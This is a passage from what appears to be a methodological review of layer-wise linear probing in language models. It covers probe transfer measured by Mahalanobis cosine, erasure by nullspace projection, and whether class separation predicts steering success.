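The retraction of the claim about order depends on how each concept's curve is summarised. The first version reported a median rank correlation of 0.47 between each model's order of concepts and the overall order. Placing each concept at its highest-scoring zone gives a new value of 0.05, which is not significant, but placing it at its tallest peak gives 0.43 on the same data. *Echoes of BERT* (2025) reports that modern language models process syntax in early layers, semantics in middle layers and discourse in late layers. These broad categories may well have an order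 even if seven individual concepts don't, but a result that depends this much on where each concept is placed isn't firm evidence either way.

Separation curves often have more than one peak, so reporting only the best layer hides part of the curve. The peaks can also involve different directions. Across 34 cases with several peaks, the average cosine between the directions at a shallow and a deep peak was 0.12 to 0.41, depending on the concept. A layer-wise curve may therefore join the scores of probes that read quite different features. The zones do not show where the network computes a concept. One zone in GPT-2-XL covers all 48 layers, and Henry reports that a zone's score doesn't predict how much removing the direction there matters. All the texts came from one language model, and replacing them with texts from 14 generators moved the peaks by a median of 9.4 percentage points of depth.

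A companion paper, *Geometric Evolution Maps* (Henry, 2026), proposes replacing the peak layer with the first layer after a zone ends, where the concept's direction should have settled. This layer did better than the peak in 341 of 493 combinations of concept and model. But it did better than control layers at matched depth in only 263 (53%), which is no better than chance, so the advantage came from probing deeper and not from the zone's boundary.

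### A recommended figure

The figure should have two panels with a shared depth axis. The upper panel shows the scores:

| Element | How to draw it |
|---|---|
| Probe on the trained network | Solid line, with a bootstrap band that covers the whole curve |
| Untrained copies of the network | Dashed line for the mean, with a band over several initialisations |
| Random directions or a control task | Thin line with a band, from the same items and the same folding rule |
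| Word counts or another input baseline | Horizontal dotted line |
| Floor for the maximum | Horizontal line at the 95th percentile of the floor's highest value over layers |
| Layer chosen on validation data | Star at its test score |
| Highest test score | Open circle, for comparison only |

Jeon and colleagues draw most of these elements, and their results show why the untrained curve is needed. The largest lead of an intermediate layer over the output layer was 0.202, but the untrained copy had nearly the same curve, so the lead came from the architecture. More than one untrained copy is needed, because two untrained copies of the same model differed by 0.030 on average and by up to 0.115.

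The lower panel shows each layer's score minus that of a reference layer, with a band from the paired bootstrap. The reference should be fixed before looking at the test scores, and the layer chosen on validation data is a natural choice. Unlike the upper panel, this one shows which layers are distinguishable from the reference layer. Bars along its base can show how often each layer scored highest in the resamples, so that readers see the spread of peak layers instead of a single layer. If AUC exceeds about 0.99 over much of the upper panel, the solid line and all its floors should switch to $d'$.

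The caption should give the number of items in each class, the number of groups if items are related, and what was resampled to compute the bands. It should also give the details that changed Noël's scores: the exact prompts, which tokens contribute to the activation, any truncation, and which layers were candidates for the maximum. If the label comes from a contrast between two prompts, the figure should show a thin curve for each of several wordings, because a band computed by resampling only items leaves out the variation between wordings.

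## Test whether the score predicts transfer and use by the network

A layer-wise curve ranks layers by how well probes do on one dataset. Researchers usually also want the ranking to hold when they use probes to monitor new text or to explain which information the network uses. They can test the first by applying the probes to a new dataset, and the second by changing the activations along each probe's direction and measuring the effect on the network's output.

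### Compare two probes by their scores, not their weights

Researchers often judge whether a probe will transfer by taking the cosine between its direction and that of a reference probe trained on the new dataset. The cosine weights all dimensions equally, including those along which the new data hardly vary. Suppose the new data's activations vary along two uncorrelated axes, with variances of 100 and 1. The directions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ have a cosine of 0, but the first axis dominates both probes' scores, so the scores have a correlation of 99/101, or about 0.98.

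The Mahalanobis cosine similarity (MCS) of two directions $u$ and $v$ takes this variation into account:

$$\mathrm{MCS}(u, v) = \frac{u^\top \Sigma\, v}{\sqrt{u^\top \Sigma\, u}\;\sqrt{v^\top \Sigma\, v}}$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the new data, with both classes pooled. MCS is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on those data.

Ying and colleagues trained logistic-regression probes on 24 datasets about truthfulness, gender and general text classification. They split each new dataset in half, used one half to fit the reference probe and estimate the covariance, and measured the transferred probe's AUC on the other half. A straight line through the resulting points fits far better with MCS than with the ordinary cosine:

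| Model and datasets | $R^2$ with MCS | $R^2$ with ordinary cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.980 | 0.441 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.976 | 0.723 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general benchmarks | 0.936 | 0.057 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.935 | 0.530 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.994 | 0.656 |

The Llama-3.3-70B rows use layer 33. At layers 20, 50 and 65, $R^2$ with MCS was between 0.963 and 0.990 for truthfulness.

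### Why the relationship is nearly a straight line

Let $s$ be the transferred probe's $d'$ on the new data, and let $z$ be the Fisher distance, the largest $d'$ that any direction achieves there. If the classes are balanced and the reference probe points along the best direction, the formula that Ying and colleagues prove can be written as

$$\mathrm{MCS} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}} \bigg/ \frac{z}{\sqrt{4+z^2}}$$

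The numerator is the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the labels. The denominator is the same correlation for the reference probe, and it approaches 1 when $z$ is large.

For normal scores, AUC also depends only on $s$. Both AUC and MCS flatten as $s$ grows, so a plot of one against the other is nearly straight. At $s$ = 1, 2 and 3, MCS is 0.45, 0.71 and 0.83 when $z$ is large, and AUC is 0.76, 0.92 and 0.98. A straight line with the theoretical slope at the centre, $1/\sqrt{\pi} \approx 0.56$, predicts AUCs of 0.75, 0.90 and 0.97. The line fails near the top, where it eventually predicts an AUC above 1.

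The relationship weakens under the four conditions in the table. Ying and colleagues tested the first two on real activations and the others on simulated data.

| Condition | Reason | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Within-class covariance in place of total covariance | MCS becomes $s/z$, which does not flatten | 0.83 |
| Difference-of-means reference probe | The reference no longer points along the best direction | 0.79 |
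| Fisher distances between 0.1 and 2 | Each dataset has its own slope | 0.67 |
| Positive shares from 50% down to 0.4% | The slope steepens as the classes become less balanced | 0.84 |

### The Fisher distances come from the fitting data

Ying and colleagues rule out small Fisher distances in their real data, where the estimates run from 22 to 2,725. These estimates measure separation on the fitting halves, so overfitting probably inflates them. The fitting halves contain roughly 185 to 4,000 items, while the activations have 3,584 to 8,192 dimensions. When there are fewer items than dimensions, the within-class covariance has no inverse, and the estimated distance can be infinite without a correction. For the Fisher direction, Ying and colleagues add $10^{-6}$ to each diagonal entry of this covariance. If they also do this for the distances, the size of the distances depends heavily on that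 constant.

Because of the overfitting, the near-perfect $R^2$ mostly shows that a probe separates one random half of a dataset about as well as the other. When a reference direction has a Fisher distance above 20 on its own fitting data, its scores there correlate with the labels at 0.995 or more. MCS is then almost the same as the correlation between the transferred probe's scores and the true labels.

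This explains why the ordinary cosine predicts transfer poorly, but it cannot predict transfer until the new data are labelled, and a researcher with those labels could compute the AUC directly. Ying and colleagues acknowledge the need for labels and suggest finding the reference direction with an unsupervised method.

The Fisher distances would probably be much smaller on held-out data. Each probe's AUC on its own dataset exceeded 0.95, which guarantees only that $d'$ is above about 2.3. At a true Fisher distance of 3, the theoretical slope at the centre is 0.47 instead of 0.56, so the datasets might not all fall on one line if the distances were estimated without overfitting.

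All the probes had high AUCs on their own data, but their AUCs on other datasets varied across pairs of training and test datasets. A high AUC on the original data therefore did not guarantee transfer.

### Sharper boundaries can lose more on new data

Measures of separation have the same limitation. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, probed nine instruction-tuned models for whether a prompt was unsafe. They trained on six safety benchmarks and tested on a seventh, holding out each in turn. At each layer, they measured the separation between safe and unsafe prompts as $|d'|/\sqrt{2}$ along a difference-of-means direction and a logistic-regression direction, then averaged over the last third of the layers.

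Converted to $d'$, the separation for logistic regression was 3.96 on the training benchmarks and 1.20 on the three hardest new benchmarks. For the difference of means, it was 1.50 and 1.34. Logistic regression therefore separated the new data slightly less well, despite its much larger separation in training.

Part of the fall is due to overfitting, because the training figures come from the prompts used to fit the directions. Sim and Park's AUCs for probes that combine the scores from all layers allow a fairer comparison. When the probes were trained on all seven benchmarks, logistic regression had an AUC of 0.886 on held-out prompts from the three hard benchmarks, and the difference of means had 0.854. When each benchmark was left out of training in turn, logistic regression averaged 0.822 and the difference of means 0.839.

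The order still reverses, but mainly because of ToxicChat, a benchmark of real user prompts, where the difference of means scored 0.877 and logistic regression scored 0.799. On BeaverTails, logistic regression scored higher, 0.767 to 0.733. Across all seven benchmarks, the two methods tied at 0.889. These results are a reason not to choose a probe by its separation on the fitting data, but they don't show that one method always transfers better. They also don't show which individual layers transfer best, because the separation figures average over layers.

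### The size of the drop depends on the new data

In Mishra and colleagues' study of medical questions, the new writing styles lowered AUC by about 0.10, and medical specialties absent from training lowered it by about 0.03. Probes trained on one exam dataset, MedQA, lost 0.12 on medical questions from the MMLU benchmark and 0.21 on another exam dataset, MedMCQA. The MMLU and MedMCQA tests used the same probes and layers, so a score from MedQA alone could not have predicted both drops.

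The way the layers were chosen makes changing the style look less harmful than changing the dataset. For each style, the reported AUC is the highest that any layer reached on that style's test items. For the new datasets, the reported AUC comes from the layer that did best on the original textbook-style questions. Choosing the best layer again for each style recovers some of the lost AUC, partly by chance.

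A typical sweep also had eight layers whose confidence intervals overlapped the best layer's. With so many near-ties, it would be hard to tell whether the layers' ranking carries over to new data.

### Removing one direction leaves the information in place

Ravichander and colleagues (2021) found that probes can decode properties the network does not need for its task, so good transfer would not show that the network uses the property.

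Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) introduced amnesic probing to test whether a network uses a property. The researcher erases the property from the activations, runs the rest of the network on the altered activations, and measures how the network's behaviour changes. Elazar and colleagues reported that a probe's performance on a property did not correlate with that property's importance for the task.

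The erasure uses iterative nullspace projection:

1. Fit a probe to the activations.
2. Remove each activation's component along the probe's direction.
3. Fit a new probe to what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance.
4. Remove all the directions found in this way while the network is running.

Many studies stop after removing a single direction, given by a unit vector $\hat{w}$, by replacing $h$ with $h - (h \cdot \hat{w})\hat{w}$. They take a large drop in task accuracy as evidence that the network needs the property, and no drop as evidence that it doesn't. Jiang checked whether the removal works by fitting a new probe afterwards, using networks with four layers and 128 dimensions that tracked the parity of a bit string, a sequence of permutations or the nesting depth of brackets. In 58 of 60 combinations of task, architecture and random seed, the new probe's accuracy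 was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

Removing the part of an activation that a probe uses may not show whether the network needs the label. Suppose an activation stores a label twice, as $h = (y, y)$, and the probe uses only the first coordinate. Removing that coordinate disables the probe, but a new probe can use the second. If the network also uses the first coordinate, its output gets worse even though the label is still available. If it uses only the second, its output doesn't change.

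### What changes after repeated removal

Jiang then applied the full procedure, with a limit of 100 directions, and compared it with removing the same number of random directions. The table gives averages over four seeds for some of the networks. The last two columns show what share of its above-chance accuracy each network lost.

| Task and network | Directions removed | New probe's accuracy | Loss: probe directions | Loss: random directions |
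|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Permutations, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100 | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Bracket depth, transformer | 100 | 0.314 | 0.932 | 0.586 |

Chance is 0.5 for parity and 0.167 for permutations. The two Mamba-2 rows are the clearest evidence of use, because after the targeted removal a new linear probe recovers almost nothing and the network fails, while random removals do little harm.

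The other rows are harder to interpret. In one of the four Mamba networks, erasing parity at the tested layer did not reduce performance, so that network could solve the task without linearly decodable parity there. The LSTM failed after the erasure even though a new probe could still read parity with 86% accuracy. As with removing a single direction, the failure may come from damage to the form in which the network reads parity. For bracket depth, removing 100 of 128 dimensions is destructive whichever directions they are, so a comparison at 32 directions is more informative. In the transformer, removing 32 bracket-depth directions caused a loss of 0.829, compared with 0.038 for random directions.

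Jiang concludes that repeated removal reverses the earlier result on parity and permutations, where removing one direction caused a drop of at most 4.9%. But an appendix lists single-direction drops on parity of 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, so the difference between single and repeated removal may be smaller than the main text suggests. The finding that a new probe recovers does not depend on these figures.

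Even complete erasure only removes what linear probes can read. A network may still use a nonlinear form of the property.

### Two technical errors that can produce a false zero

A probe fitted to standardised activations has weights in standardised units. The researcher divides each weight by that dimension's standard deviation to get a direction in the original space. This gives more weight to dimensions that hardly vary, so the activations may vary little along the resulting direction. In a pretrained Mamba model fine-tuned on parity, the variance along the probe's direction was about the same as along a random one, and removing that direction reduced accuracy above chance by 0.02%. Removing about 255 directions reduced it by 89%. Jiang disregards single-direction results when the variance along the direction is less than three times that along a random one.

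The probe and the intervention also have to use the same vector. For Pythia models, common software returns the last layer's activation after a final normalisation, while an intervention on the last block changes the vector before that normalisation. A researcher who overlooks this will train the probe on one vector and remove the direction from another.

### The best layer for the probe and the layer where removal hurts most

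Jiang compared probe accuracy with the effect of removing the probe's direction across the layers of pretrained models fine-tuned to track bracket depth. In Pythia-160M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 11, but removing the direction lowered task accuracy most at layer 7, by 30 percentage points. In Mamba-130M, probe accuracy peaked at layer 23, where removal lowered task accuracy by 0.7 points, compared with 46 points at layer 19. Jiang concludes that the layer with the best probe is not the one where removal has the largest effect.

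The distance between the peaks partly reflects saturation. Jiang recommends breaking near-ties by choosing the shallowest layer within 0.5 points of the maximum. In the erasure experiments on bracket depth, the first readable layer was between 6 and 10 for Pythia-160M, depending on the seed, and between 20 and 23 for Mamba. Layer 7 is within Pythia's range, and layer 19 is just below Mamba's. In the larger Pythia-410M, the peaks were further apart, at layers 22 and 9, but the standard deviation of the largest drop over four seeds was greater than its mean.

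These comparisons also rely on removing one direction, so they measure how sensitive each layer is to that change. Mamba's late activations can still matter even though its late layers have low sensitivity. When Jiang copied the activation at layer 22 from one input into a run on another, the copied activation restored 98% of the difference in the model's output for bracket depth.

### Does separation predict steering better than AUC?

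Steering adds a direction to the activations instead of removing it. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* compares $d'$ with steering success on 36 datasets of questions about an assistant's behaviour, such as whether it prefers a small reward now to a larger one later. The steering vector was the difference of means at layer 13 of Llama 2-7B-Chat. Datasets with higher $d'$ along this vector tended to have a larger average steering effect and fewer prompts on which steering had the opposite effect. The share of such prompts ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets.

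The thesis also finds that AUC correlates with $d'$, but it doesn't compare AUC with steering success, so its results don't show which metric predicts steering better. The two would often predict it equally well, because for normal scores AUC always increases with $d'$. Both metrics then rank the datasets in the same order and have the same rank correlation with steering success. They can differ if the scores are far from normal or if several datasets have an AUC of 1. The most steerable datasets had fully separated classes, so they would all have an AUC of 1, but $d'$ could still rank them.

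Part of the link between $d'$ and the size of the effect may come from the length of the steering vectors. Each vector is added at its full length, and a larger gap between the class means gives both a longer vector and, other things being equal, a higher $d'$. Repeating the experiment with vectors of equal length would test this. Vector length has less influence on the share of prompts that move the wrong way, because that share depends on the direction of the effect and not on its size.

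The direction along which separation is measured also matters. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* found no significant correlation between separation along the Fisher direction and separation along the steering vector. Overfitting may be the reason, since the paper fits the Fisher direction to 1,000 activations of 4,096 dimensions each and measures $d'$ on the same activations. It makes more sense to predict an intervention's effect from $d'$ measured on held-out items along the direction that the intervention will use.

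These comparisons are all between datasets at a single layer, so they don't show that the layer with the highest $d'$ is the best one to steer.

### Which metrics have passed such tests

No metric has clearly passed either test as a way of ranking layers. The evidence on transfer covers AUC and $d'$, and comes mostly from comparisons between datasets or fitting methods. The evidence on interventions is strongest for $d'$, but only across datasets. Jiang's comparison across layers and the result from Elazar and colleagues are both evidence against using accuracy to predict the effect of a removal. Henry's result for the scores of concept allocation zones is similar.

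Mehrafarin and Konstas link AUC to an intervention differently, through labels that record whether inserting an activation led to the correct answer. Their AUC shows how well a probe predicts the effect of inserting a whole activation. It does not show the effect of changing the activation only along the probe's direction.

Comparable tests seem to be missing for log loss, calibration error, selectivity and codelength. Some studies measure calibration on new data, but that does not test whether a layer's calibration on the original data predicts how well its probe will perform on new data.

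A direct test would compute every metric at every layer on the same held-out items. The researcher would then measure the AUC of each layer's probe on several new datasets and the effect of an equal-sized intervention at each layer. The rank correlation between each metric and each outcome across layers would show which metric predicts that outcome best. Because neighbouring layers have similar activations, 32 layers provide far fewer than 32 independent observations, so the test would have to cover many properties and models.
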